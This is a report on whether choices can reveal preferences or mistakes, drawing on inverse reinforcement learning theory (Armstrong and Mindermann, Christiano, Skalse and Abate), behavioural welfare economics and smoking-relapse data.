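The cue-triggered account is a simple version of Bernheim and Rangel's model. In the reversed account, the woman wants to smoke everywhere but is anti-rational: when she plans, she chooses the option she likes least. She therefore abstains at home, and smokes near the bar only because a cue overrides her planning. Nobody would take this account seriously, but her choices do not refute it. Even her payments to the clinic fit, since an anti-rational smoker would buy the service if it were the option she liked least.

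An assistant that knew only her policy could therefore do a lot of harm. Suppose it decides whether she smokes, and each action has a reward between −1 and 1. If it chooses wrongly, she can lose as much as 2. Tossing a coin would limit her expected loss to 1, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

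### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. One might hope that it would rule out the absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

Whichever pair is correct, running its planner on its reward gives the policy, so a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The fully rational, anti-rational and indifferent accounts come very close to this minimum, because each needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. The fully rational account, for example, gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else. Reversing an account also adds very little code, since it only changes two signs, one in the reward and one in the planner.

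The result depends partly on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which a single character stood for the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as changing a sign, take little code. They also considered measuring simplicity by running time as well as length, and the indifferent account is still among the simplest. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent account, whose reward is zero everywhere, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the fully rational and anti-rational accounts.

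"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" conjectures, but does not prove, that the correct pair of planner and reward function is more complex than the absurd pairs. The conjecture rests on the fact that real biases are full of detail, which a correct planner would have to reproduce. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The case against relying on simplicity does not depend on this conjecture. Even if the correct pair were the simplest of all, its reversal would be almost as simple, and an assistant that adopted the reversal would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

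People nonetheless judge one another's aims and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that they cannot have learned all of these assumptions from observation.

It may also help to look at the process behind a choice. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be trying to charm him by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that he will. An observer who could read the procedure in her head, and knew what each step meant, would see which information she used. The experiments that separated wanting from liking in rats are an attempt to get this kind of evidence.

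### A complete record and the model of error

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano describes the "easy goal inference problem", in which an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version far from solved.

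Machine-learning researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but the table already predicts the smoker perfectly. A machine that used it could imitate her, including her lapses. To act better than she does, the machine would need a model of her mistakes to identify which parts of her behaviour to drop. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair", and he expects it to be at least as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour.

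Simple error models have worked in narrow domains where people act almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. Christiano doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. His argument is informal, but the theorem about planners and rewards supports its central point, since the observer in that theorem has a complete policy.

### When the observer knows how the person plans

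Most of the difficulty disappears if the observer can assume that the agent never errs. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an experimenter who can change what each action leads to and watches the agent behave optimally in every new environment. They proved that a small number of environments is enough to recover the reward function, up to the choice of units and zero point. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 represent the same preferences as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The one exception is an agent that is indifferent to everything, because any behaviour is optimal for it.

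A few experiments can reveal a lot about preferences, as the example of a mouse in a maze shows. Suppose the mouse likes cheese best, grain less and an empty box least, and that cheese has a value of 1 and the empty box a value of 0. The experimenter offers one corridor that leads to grain and another that leads to cheese half the time and to an empty box otherwise. If the mouse takes the grain, grain is worth at least 0.5. The experimenter then raises the chance of cheese to 75 percent, and keeps adjusting it so that each choice halves the remaining range. After ten choices, she knows the value of grain to within about a thousandth. But if the mouse might be making mistakes, the same ten choices are consistent with any value.

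Knowing the exact form of a person's bias is not always enough either. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied people whose plans change as time passes. A common model of such people is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $t$ periods away has a weight of

$$d(t)=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

The weight falls steeply at first and more slowly later, so the present gets extra importance, much as it does with present bias.

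In their example, with $k=1$, a person can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise in the next period for a reward of −16, and receive a reward of 30 a period later. At any point before exercising, she can go home instead for a reward of 0. At the outset, buying and exercising looks worthwhile because it is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and does not use it. A sophisticated person foresees this and does not buy. The person Skalse and Abate call resolute sticks to her original plan, so she buys the membership and exercises.

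Now compare this naive gym-goer with another one who enjoys owning a membership but gets no lasting benefit from exercise.

| | Wants to be fit | Enjoys owning a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit of exercise | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, compared with going home | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising after buying, compared with going home | −1 | −1 |
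| Best plan if she did not discount the future | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

The two face the same difference in value at each decision, so they behave identically, even under the softmax formula, in which the probability of each action depends only on such differences. An observer who knew that both are naive and exactly how they discount could watch them forever without learning which one would be grateful to be made to exercise.

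Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, for any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting, the consistent kind. The only exception is when both kinds of discounting give the next period the same relative weight.

Their theorem concerns what an observer can learn from a single environment, so experiments that change the environment may still help. If the benefit arrived at the moment of exercise, the woman who wants to be fit would exercise, because 30 − 16 is positive, and the other would still go home. An observer who knew how they discount could then tell them apart.

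### A mistake that reveals a taste

Kőszegi and Rabin proved that choices alone cannot show what makes people better off, but they are optimistic about what choices can show once an economist adds reasonable assumptions. They suggest starting where a person's preferences are obvious, using her choices there to infer her mistaken beliefs, and then using those beliefs to interpret her choices elsewhere.

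In one example, a woman bets on a coin. The bet $(x, y)$ pays her $x$ dollars if the next flip is heads and $y$ dollars if it is tails. The example assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands.

| Previous flips | She chooses | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads | (85, 120) | (120, 90) |
| Three tails | (120, 85) | (90, 120) |
| None | (120, 90) | (85, 120) |
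| None | (90, 120) | (120, 85) |

Before seeing any flips, a gambler chooses the coin bet with the larger total payout. After three heads, she accepts a smaller total to win more on tails. If she is trying to maximise her expected winnings, she must think tails is more than about 54 percent likely. She is committing the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads.

Now suppose the prizes are fruit. After three heads, she prefers a bet that pays 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to one that pays 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. After three tails, she again picks a 4-fruit bet, this time with the oranges on heads. Before she has seen any flips, she prefers the 5-fruit bets. She gives up fruit for what she believes is a better chance of oranges, so she must like oranges more than apples. An economist who assumed she knew the flips were independent would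 be puzzled, because the bets she picks after the streaks pay fewer oranges on average than the ones she turns down.

Her mistake also affects how strongly she must prefer oranges. Suppose each extra piece of a given fruit adds the same value. If she thinks tails is 80 percent likely, an orange must be worth more than about 1.45 apples to her. If she thinks it is 60 percent likely, an orange must be worth more than 3.5 apples. Further bets for money would measure her belief more exactly and so narrow the estimate of her taste.

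The economist can also say which options would be good for her. Suppose she can bet on the coin that has just landed heads three times, choosing between (120, 90) and (85, 120), or on a new coin, choosing between (120, 89) and (84, 120). On the old coin she picks (85, 120), which is worth 102.50 dollars on average. On the new coin she picks (120, 89), which is worth 104.50 dollars on average. She is better off with the new coin, but she might choose the old one because its bets pay slightly more and she thinks she can predict how it will land.

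One could defend her as rational by saying that she enjoys betting on tails after three heads. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that the theory of mistakes is better economics because it predicts what she will do with new bets, whereas the rational version needs a new taste for each one. This is a good reason to prefer the theory of mistakes for prediction. But a rational version with enough added tastes still fits her choices, and the economist rules it out by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, which almost everyone would grant. The smoker's case is harder because there is no equally uncontroversial choice that would help us learn about her errors.

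### Prices and limited attention

Failing to notice a product is another kind of mistake that choices can reveal under the right assumptions. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) models shoppers who ignore any product priced above a personal threshold. The shoppers all have the same income and preferences, and differ only in their thresholds.

To learn what the product is worth to shoppers, an economist looks for the lowest price at which nobody buys it. If some shoppers are attentive at every price, the last buyers stop buying because the product is no longer worth its price. Since everyone has the same preferences, the price at which they stop is the product's value to every shopper. Shoppers who stopped buying at a lower price did so by mistake.

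In one of Patel's examples, everyone would take the product if it were free, and the share of buyers falls steadily to zero as the price rises to 3 dollars. Raising the price from 1 dollar to 2 therefore reduces the share from two thirds to one third. If the shoppers are rational and have different tastes, those who stopped buying valued the product at between 1 and 2 dollars, so each loses less than 1 dollar. If they have the same tastes but limited attention, the product is worth at least 3 dollars to all of them, so those who stopped buying it at 1 dollar each lose at least 2. Continuing buyers lose 1 dollar in either case. The average loss across all shoppers is 50 cents in the rational model and at least 1 dollar in the attention model.

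Price data cannot show which model is right, because Patel proved that the attention model can reproduce any data that fit a standard class of rational models, in which people differ in taste and their income does not affect what they buy. The assumption that everyone has the same preferences is also very strong, and Patel acknowledges that it leads the economist to judge one shopper's welfare by the choices of others.

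Other methods rely on different assumptions. According to Patel, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl let both tastes and attention vary and showed that price changes can separate the two, but only for two specific models of attention. Chetty and colleagues ran an experiment in which demand fell when displayed prices included a sales tax that shoppers otherwise saw only at the till. They assumed that people choose correctly when they can see the full price.

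Prices could separate the smoker's mistakes from her preferences in a similar way. If a price is high enough to deter all deliberate smoking, any smoking that remains is a mistake. But an observer would have to know that the price was high enough and that smokers in the hot mode ignore it. Bernheim and Rangel assume that they do, but Loewenstein does not.

### Sorting choices by type

Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, asked more generally when an analyst can separate a mixture of behavioural types. A type can be a kind of person, or a state that one person moves in and out of, such as the hot mode. They write

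$$p=M\pi$$

Here $p$ lists how often the analyst observes each option being chosen, and $\pi$ (no longer a policy) lists the unknown share of each type. The matrix $M$ gives the probability that each type chooses each option. The analyst need not know these probabilities in advance, but must know which are zero, for example that vegans never choose meat.

The main requirement is that the analyst can match every type with a different option that the type might choose. Otherwise, the analyst cannot infer the shares of the types from the choice shares, however much data there is. This is why the smoker's 100 weeks could not identify $q$ and $h$. There are three types of week, in which she abstains, smokes because she prefers to, or smokes because of a cue. But she has only two options, and she chooses the same one in both types of smoking week.

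Adding another option can help separate preferences from mistakes. Suppose a shop also sells cigarettes to people who order them a day ahead, and that she orders ahead only in weeks when she prefers to smoke. Each type of week now has an option that she chooses only in that type of week. If she smokes in 20 weeks and has ordered ahead in 5 of them, at least 5 of the 20 reflect her preferences. To work out how many do, the analyst needs to know how often she orders ahead when she prefers to smoke. If she does so half the time, she preferred to smoke in 10 weeks and made a mistake in the other 10. If she always does so, she made a mistake in 15.

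Kops and colleagues show that observing each person choose three times is enough to recover these probabilities too, except in rare cases, if the types differ enough in what they might choose. Each person must remain the same type all three times, and her choices must be independent given that type. This assumption may suit vegans better than smokers, since a smoker's hot mode would have to last through three separate decisions. The result also does not identify which type is making mistakes. In the example, the conclusion about mistakes comes from assuming that cues never lead to advance orders.

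### Smoking estimates that assume no mistakes

Economists have also estimated detailed models of smoking, assuming that smokers make no mistakes. Hai and Heckman (2022), in *The Causal Effects of Youth Cigarette Addiction and Education*, used survey records of 1,605 American men from age 15 up to age 33. In their model, which extends Becker and Murphy's, young men decide whether to smoke, study or work part-time, and how much to save, while "fully aware" of how smoking now will affect them later.

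Hai and Heckman used differences in cigarette prices between states and over time to help estimate how much the men valued smoking. They assumed that individual smokers do not affect prices and that the taste for smoking does not depend directly on age. In the main step, they estimated 44 quantities by matching the model to 105 features of the data, such as the rate at which men took up smoking at each age. On average, the model missed each feature by 1.58 times its standard error, which they regard as a good fit.

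They estimate that a typical 18-year-old smoker gets over three times as much extra utility from cigarettes as from other goods of the same cost, but some of the smoking behind this estimate could be mistaken. In their model, past smoking makes the next cigarette more valuable, while in Bernheim and Rangel's it makes unwanted smoking more likely. Either effect could explain why people who have smoked more are more likely to smoke now.

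The treatment of self-control raises the same problem. Hai and Heckman measured non-cognitive abilities with questions on topics such as stealing, lying and trouble concentrating. They found that men with greater non-cognitive abilities get less utility from smoking. They suggest that self-control, knowledge of the harm or the influence of friends could explain this, but do not try to separate these explanations. If a man smokes more because he is worse at resisting cues, this appears in the model as a stronger taste for cigarettes.

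The assumption matters most for their policy conclusions. They calculate that an additional 40 percent tax on cigarettes, with the revenue spent on tuition subsidies, would raise college attendance among would-be smokers from 30 to 36 percent. They add that the tax would not increase smokers' utility. Their model assumes that smokers already choose what is best for them, so there are no mistakes for a tax to correct.

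Gordon and Sun (2014), in *A Dynamic Model of Rational Addiction*, used 118 weeks of purchase records from 584 people in a large city in the American Midwest. People can buy cigarettes in bulk when they are cheap, so a large purchase may reflect stockpiling rather than heavier smoking. To separate the two, Gordon and Sun compared a model that included both addiction and stockpiling with models that included only one. The model with both fitted cigarette purchases best. Adding addiction did not improve the fit for the same people's purchases of crackers and butter.

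This is good evidence that past smoking affects later purchases. Estimated demand for cigarettes was also about 35 percent more responsive to price when the model took addiction into account. But none of the models allowed for mistakes, so comparing them cannot show whether the smokers made any. Gordon and Sun also assumed a weekly discount factor of 0.995 rather than estimating it. At that rate, a benefit a year away has about 77 percent of the weight of one today. They did not calculate whether taxes would make smokers better off, because they lacked data on health and medical costs. Even with those data, they would have had to decide whether each purchase was what the smoker wanted.

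### The assumption behind each positive result

Each successful inference combines choices with an assumption that the choices cannot confirm. An observer applying any of these methods to the smoker would need an independent reason to think that some of her choices or statements match her preferences.

| Evidence | What the observer can infer | Assumption that makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in several environments (Amin and Singh) | The reward function, apart from its units and zero point | The agent always acts optimally |
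| Bets on a coin (Kőszegi and Rabin) | A false belief, and then a taste for oranges | The value of money does not depend on the coin, and she holds the same belief when the prizes are fruit |
| Sales at different prices (Patel) | The value of a product and the loss from a price rise | Shoppers have the same preferences, and some pay attention at every price |
| Shares of each option chosen (Kops and colleagues) | The share of each type and, with three occasions, how each type chooses | The analyst knows which options each type never chooses |
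| Smoking histories and cigarette prices (Hai and Heckman) | The value of smoking and the weight on the future | Smokers understand the consequences and choose what is best for them |
| Cigarette purchases (Gordon and Sun) | The strength of addiction and the response to price | Smokers choose optimally, with a known discount factor |

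## Evidence from stated intentions and relapse rates

A smoker who decides to quit states a preference that an observer can compare with what she does next. In *Behavioral Public Economics*, Bernheim and Rangel (2005) argue that economists who depart from revealed preference must appeal to evidence other than choices, and this comparison is one source of such evidence. In their policy paper of the same year, they suggest measuring how many people smoke again within about a week of deciding to quit unconditionally.

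### Smoking again within a week

In Bernheim and Rangel's model, someone who tries to abstain smokes only if a cue puts her into the hot mode. The share of quitters who smoke within a week is therefore their average probability of entering the hot mode that week. If 100 people decide on Sunday to quit and 20 of them smoke before the next Sunday, the probability is 20 percent and all 20 made a mistake. An economist can conclude this without knowing how much anyone enjoys smoking or how heavily they discount the future.

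The conclusion holds only if the quitters were sincere and still wanted to abstain when they smoked. A man who never meant to quit, but said he would to please his doctor, makes no mistake when he smokes. The decision to quit must also be unconditional, because a woman who resolves to quit unless work becomes stressful makes no mistake by smoking in a stressful week. The short period makes a change of preference less likely, since a divorce or job loss is less likely in a week than in a year.

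The result also depends on the precautions quitters take. In the earlier example, the smoker's hot-mode probability was 40 percent if she lived as she liked and 20 percent if she avoided cues. A relapse rate of 20 percent could come from people who are moderately sensitive to cues and go to parties, or from very sensitive people who stay at home. To tell these groups apart, an economist would need to know how the quitters spent the week.

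### A rough estimate from national surveys

Bernheim and Rangel did not carry out the estimate, but they cite figures that allow a crude version of it. In 2000, 70 percent of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely, 41 percent stopped for at least a day in an attempt to quit, and 4.7 percent abstained for more than three months. If the last two figures are shares of the same group, about 11.5 percent of the people who tried to quit lasted three months. Suppose that everyone who tries has the same probability $p$ of smoking in each of the 13 weeks. Then

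$$(1-p)^{13}=\frac{0.047}{0.41}\approx 0.115$$

and $p$ is about 15 percent a week.

CancerNetwork's *Cigarette Smoking Among Adults United States, 2000*, a summary of the government survey, shows that the two shares describe different groups. The 41 percent were still smoking when interviewed, so they do not include anyone who had succeeded in quitting. They number 15.7 million, which is 41 percent of the roughly 38 million people who smoked every day, not of all 46.5 million smokers. The 4.7 percent is a share of everyone who had smoked during the preceding year.

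Correcting for this makes little difference. Of every 100 people who smoked during the year, 4.7 had quit for at least three months. If 41 percent of the rest had tried and failed, about 44 people tried in all, and 10.7 percent of them succeeded. The weekly risk of relapse rises to about 16 percent.

Surveys that cover a whole year probably make quitting smoking look easier than it is, because smokers seem to forget older failed attempts, especially brief ones. *Estimated Failure to Report Unsuccessful Quit Attempts by Type of Cessation Aid* used reports of 5,892 failed attempts by smokers in England over the previous year. If people had started these attempts at an even rate through the year, about 2 percent would have begun in the last week, but 4.1 percent of those reported did.

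The latest official figures are for 2022. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) reports that 67.7 percent of American adults who smoked wanted to quit, 53.3 percent had tried in the past year, and 8.8 percent had recently succeeded, stopping for at least six months. The National Cancer Institute, which defines the groups slightly differently, puts attempts at 53.0 percent and successes at 9.6 percent. On its figures, 18 percent of those who tried lasted six months, which implies a relapse risk of about 6 percent a week if the risk is constant.

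The newer definition of success covers 26 weeks instead of 13, so we can't conclude that the risk of a mistake has more than halved since 2000. If the risk had stayed at 15 percent every week, only about 1 percent of quitters would last 26 weeks. Most of those who get through the early weeks evidently face a much lower risk later.

### The first days are the most dangerous

In studies that follow quitters from the first day, the risk of relapse falls quickly. *Modelling continuous abstinence rates over time from clinical trials of pharmacological interventions* (Jackson, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) notes that only about a quarter of people who try to quit unaided are still abstinent after a week. The paper combines results from 43 trials of smoking medicines, each with 12 weeks of treatment. Of the participants given a placebo, 8.3 percent abstained for the whole year. Of those who were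 abstinent when treatment ended, 56.5 percent remained so at the end of the year, so roughly 15 percent must have lasted the first 12 weeks.

*Predictors of smoking relapse among self-quitters* (1992) describes 235 adults who tried to stop smoking on their own initiative. About 62 percent had relapsed within two weeks. The table gives the constant weekly risk of relapse that would produce these figures.

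| Group | Period | Share who abstained throughout | Implied weekly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided quitters | First week | About 25 percent | 75 percent |
| Quitters in the 1992 study | First 2 weeks | 38 percent | 38 percent |
| Placebo groups | First 12 weeks | About 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Placebo groups, if abstinent at week 12 | Next 40 weeks | 56.5 percent | 1.4 percent |

The groups are not strictly comparable, but the fall within the placebo groups is large enough to rule out a constant risk. Jackson and colleagues fitted several kinds of curve to test this. A constant risk produces an exponential curve, in which the same proportion of the remaining abstainers relapses every week. The placebo results fitted a power curve better, in which the share still abstinent after time $t$ is proportional to $t^{-k}$ for some constant $k$. The risk at time $t$ is then $k/t$, so it is ten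 times as high in week 2 as in week 20.

There is less evidence on people who quit smoking without treatment. The review *Shape of the relapse curve and long-term abstinence among untreated smokers* (2004) found only eight relapse curves for them. Most relapses happened in the first eight days, but the curves varied considerably.

These results fit poorly with the cigarette simulation in Bernheim and Rangel's policy paper, where the hot-mode probability is at most 25 percent a week. If cues were the only reason quitters smoked, at least 75 percent would get through the first week, but only about 25 percent do. Either the assumed probability is far too low for people who have just quit, or many of them smoke in the first week for other reasons. The simulation also doesn't match the later fall in risk, because simulated smokers recover so slowly that 13 weeks of abstention would hardly change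 their hot-mode probability.

### How differences between people distort the estimate

The average risk of relapse among people who are still abstinent can fall even if each person's risk stays the same. Suppose 100 people quit smoking on the same day. Eighty have a 50 percent chance of smoking in any week, and the other 20 have a 5 percent chance. The high-risk people tend to relapse first, so almost everyone who is still abstinent soon belongs to the low-risk group.

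| Week | High-risk people still abstinent at the start | Low-risk people still abstinent at the start | Share of them who smoke that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 41 percent |
| 2 | 40 | 19 | 36 percent |
| 4 | 10 | 17 | 22 percent |
| 8 | 0.6 | 14 | 7 percent |
| 13 | 0.02 | 11 | 5 percent |

About 10 of the 100 people last 13 weeks, close to the American result for 2000. An economist who assumed that everyone faced the same constant risk of relapse would estimate it at 16 percent a week. Nobody in the example has that risk, and the average weekly risk when they quit was 41 percent. She might also conclude from the falling relapse rate that abstinence makes people less sensitive to cues, although here it has no effect on anyone.

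Smokers who try to quit differ in how often they succeed. *Smokers with Self-Reported Mental Health Conditions* compares people who had stopped for at least 24 hours. Of those with no mental health condition, 33.7 percent reached six months of abstinence, compared with 28.6 percent of those with one condition and 21.8 percent of those with more than one. VanFrank and colleagues found a wider gap by education. Similar shares of adults with a graduate degree and adults who had not finished high school wanted to quit (68 and 64 percent), but 16.8 percent of the first group had recently succeeded, compared with 4.0 percent of the second. The gap remains when only those who tried to quit are counted, with 26 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second succeeding.

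If less educated smokers are about as likely to want to quit as other smokers but fail more often, their failures seem less likely to reflect a preference for smoking. But a yes-or-no question about wanting to quit does not measure how strong the wish is, and people with less education may also have more stressful lives or less help. Only 38 percent of all smokers who tried to quit used counselling or medication.

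A one-week period avoids the distortion from combining weeks. In the example, 41 percent smoke in the first week, which is the correct average. This is a strong argument for the short period that Bernheim and Rangel suggested, and against estimating the risk of mistakes from annual surveys.

### Withdrawal and second thoughts

The first week is also when a smoker has most reason to change her mind. Suppose that a share $g$ of quitters decide during the week that quitting is not worth it and smoke deliberately, while each of the others has a probability $p$ of smoking by mistake. The share $r$ who smoke is

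$$r=g+(1-g)p \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{r-g}{1-g}$$

Jackson and colleagues report a relapse rate of 75 percent for unaided quitters. At that rate, $p$ is 75 percent if nobody changes their mind, 50 percent if half do, and zero if three quarters do. So if smokers report their lapses accurately, the relapse rate sets an upper limit on the average probability of a mistake, but no lower limit above zero.

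Withdrawal could plausibly change a smoker's mind about quitting. Its symptoms are strongest when regular smokers first stop, and fade as they continue to abstain. A woman who finds the third day much harder than she expected might reasonably decide to wait for an easier time. Becker and Murphy would call her attempt a failed experiment. *Reasons for smoking relapse according to time since quit attempt* cites earlier studies that link craving and anxiety to early relapse, and weight gain and living with smokers to later relapse, though many of these studies were small. Craving could be a sign that a smoker has wrongly predicted how much pleasure a cigarette will give, or it could simply be an unpleasant feeling that a cigarette relieves.

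The success of stop-smoking medicines is consistent with smoking being either a mistake or a rational choice. In the trials that Jackson and colleagues combined, 22.5 percent of people who took the drug varenicline abstained from smoking for a year, nearly three times the share in the placebo groups. A medicine that weakens cravings would prevent mistakes, but it would also help a rational addict who was waiting for a less painful way to stop.

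Relapses that come after withdrawal has passed are more likely to be mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel point out that people often return to a drug after they have been through the worst of quitting, sometimes after years of determined abstinence. A consistent planner would seldom go through that and then give up the benefit. But an economist studying such relapses has to wait until the people at highest risk have dropped out, and so learns little about how often those people made mistakes.

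Late relapse also has a rival explanation, which is that ex-smokers may tire of trying to stay off cigarettes. Yong and colleagues followed almost 2,000 ex-smokers in four countries, most of whom had quit years before. Two years later, 9.2 percent were smoking again, a risk of about 0.1 percent a week. The odds of relapse were 1.64 times as high among those who had been very tired of trying as among those who had not, according to *Ex-smokers who relapse may simply be tired of the effort* (2025), a news release from the journal *Addiction*. Tiredness predicted relapse better than strong urges or low confidence did.

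This result has two possible interpretations. A tired ex-smoker may decide that life without cigarettes is no longer worth the effort, and so smoke because she prefers to. Or she may still want to abstain but lack the energy to resist when a cue sets off a craving. Bernheim and Rangel's model does not include growing fatigue, since past abstention affects the chance of a mistake only by lowering the addictive state.

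Present bias can also explain why people abandon plans to quit, even when no cue prompts them to smoke. *Smoking cessation* (2007) models smokers who plan to quit but keep postponing the age at which they will do it, and tests the model with survey data from over 800 smokers. A present-biased smoker may sincerely plan to quit and then smoke deliberately when the time comes. Her relapse would count as a mistake under Bernheim and Rangel's proposal, but relapse rates have no bearing on whether her plan deserves more authority than her later choice.

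### Recording lapses as they happen

To separate a mistake from a change of mind, an observer would ideally know what a smoker intended just before she lit the cigarette. Addicts sometimes say what they intended. Bernheim and Rangel quote a description of a man who rushed out of his house to find heroin, although he knew "while it was happening" that it was a disastrous thing to do. If his account is accurate, he had not changed his mind. But he gave it afterwards, and someone who regrets an act has a motive to remember it as something he never wanted.

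Records made at the time reduce reliance on memory. Studies like Treloar Padovano and Miranda's, which followed drinkers in their everyday surroundings, can link a craving to a cue. But a craving may not lead to a drink, and someone who gives in to it may or may not endorse doing so.

*Developing a Machine Learning Model for Personalized, Predictor-Centric, Adaptive Intervention* uses smartphone app records of 387 attempts to stop vaping by 311 people with an average age of 23. About 72 percent of the attempts ended in relapse, and the median period of abstinence was less than a day, which suggests that even a week is a long time for someone who has just quit. People whose attempts failed had started with less confidence and a weaker intention to quit.

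Weak intentions are a problem for the relapse-rate method, which assumes a firm decision. An economist could exclude people who say they are unsure, but this might remove some who strongly want to quit. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, addicts know how prone they are to mistakes, so those with a high probability of entering the hot mode would truthfully report low confidence even if they wanted very much to quit. Excluding them would make mistakes look rarer than they are.

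In the 1992 study of self-quitters, people who smoked at all after their quit date had a 95 percent probability of returning to their regular pattern. Such a strong link is hard to explain with Bernheim and Rangel's model. In the model, a smoker who lapses returns to the cold mode, in an addictive state at most one step higher, and will usually make the same plan to abstain as before. One explanation is that many people smoked the first cigarette because they had already given up trying to quit.

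*Lapse-induced Surges in Craving Influence Relapse in Adult Smokers* describes an experiment that tested whether a lapse can itself make relapse more likely. The researchers compared previously abstinent smokers in a lapse condition with others in a no-lapse condition, and recorded their craving and smoking every day for 14 days. They defined relapse as seven consecutive days of smoking. At any given time, smokers in the lapse condition were about twice as likely to relapse, partly because their cravings surged. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.03 to 4.35.

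Since the experimenters arranged the lapse, an earlier decision to give up on quitting does not easily explain the difference. A single cigarette seems to make the next one more likely within days, much faster than in Bernheim and Rangel's simulation. An economist who treats every week of smoking after a lapse as a fresh decision would therefore miss the harm done by the first mistake. But it would be wrong to treat the entire relapse as a mistake if the smoker reconsidered after the first cigarette and chose to stop trying to quit.

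In *The utility of a latent-cause framework for understanding addiction phenomena*, Pisupati, Langdon and colleagues (2024) propose that people can relapse suddenly because they sort their experiences into separate contexts. Someone who stops using a drug forms a new context, in which the drug brings less pleasure or more harm, but she keeps what she learned while using it. A familiar cue or the passage of time can convince her that the old context has returned, so she again expects the old pleasure. In their simulation, this expectation grows during abstinence until it triggers a relapse. Each person's risk would then rise for a while, even as the group's average risk fell.

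The theory rests on a simulation and a review of other research, so it does not show how often this happens, but it does make the result hard to classify. Pisupati and colleagues see addiction as the brain "operating as usual, but under unusual circumstances". A person who uses a drug because she wrongly expects the pleasure of her first high may be planning carefully from a false belief. She would choose differently with accurate expectations, but no impulse overrides her plan, and her intention to abstain changes before she acts.

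### Smokers who have no intention of quitting

Relapse rates cannot measure the hot-mode probability of people who are not trying to abstain. Someone who intends to smoke does so in either mode, so her smoking record is the same whether the probability is zero or 25 percent. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if intending to smoke is her best plan in some state, it remains so whatever the probability in that state, so even a change in her sensitivity to cues would not show in her record.

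This covers a large part of most smokers' lives. Nearly half of American smokers made no attempt to quit in 2022. In the cigarette simulation, people smoke deliberately for years after becoming sensitive to cues.

An economist who assumes that these smokers have the same hot-mode probability as those who try to quit could be wrong, because people choose when to try. Someone who has just moved away from her old bar may decide to quit because she expects fewer cues, and her success would make other smokers seem less likely to relapse than they are. The reverse could also happen, since people who have smoked for longest may have more reason to quit and be more sensitive to cues. The error would matter to a government predicting how many smokers would relapse if a new health campaign persuaded them to quit.

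### What a yes-or-no intention reveals

A person can sincerely intend to do something and know that she may not do it, so the gap between intentions and actions that relapse rates measure may not be due entirely to mistakes. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the economist Charles Manski worked out in 1990 how much a yes-or-no intention reveals in the best case.

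Suppose that researchers ask smokers whether they will abstain next week. In the best case, each smoker knows her true chance of abstaining and says yes if it is at least 50 percent. Then at least half of those who say yes should abstain, and at most half of those who say no. If $i$ is the share who say yes, the share $y$ who abstain must satisfy

$$\frac{i}{2}\le y\le\frac{1+i}{2}$$

If 70 percent say yes, for instance, anywhere from 35 to 85 percent may abstain. The range is always 50 percentage points wide, however many people the researchers ask, because someone who says yes may have a 51 percent chance of abstaining or a 100 percent chance.

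The invented smoker from the start of the report says every Sunday that she will abstain, and she abstains in 80 weeks out of 100. This rate is well within the limits. Her 20 lapses do not show that she misjudged herself. She may have known all along that she had a 20 percent chance of smoking each week, and said she would abstain because that was the likelier outcome.

The national surveys asked smokers about a wish, which is weaker than a prediction. In 2000, the question was "Would you like to completely quit smoking cigarettes?" In 2022, 67.7 percent of smokers wanted to quit. If each of them had accurately predicted a better-than-even chance of quitting within a year, at least 34 percent of smokers should have succeeded. The recent rate of success is about 9 percent. Some of the gap of nearly 60 points between wanting to quit and succeeding comes from people who never tried, and a person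 can wish to be a non-smoker and still prefer smoking to the effort of stopping.

Manski recommended asking people for probabilities instead. If the smoker says she has an 80 percent chance of abstaining, an observer can compare this number with her record, and researchers can pay her for accuracy. An accurate answer shows that she understands her own behaviour, as Bernheim and Rangel's model assumes, but it does not show why she smokes. A rational addict who expects a stressful week one time in five would give the same answer as a smoker who expects a cue to overpower her one time in five.

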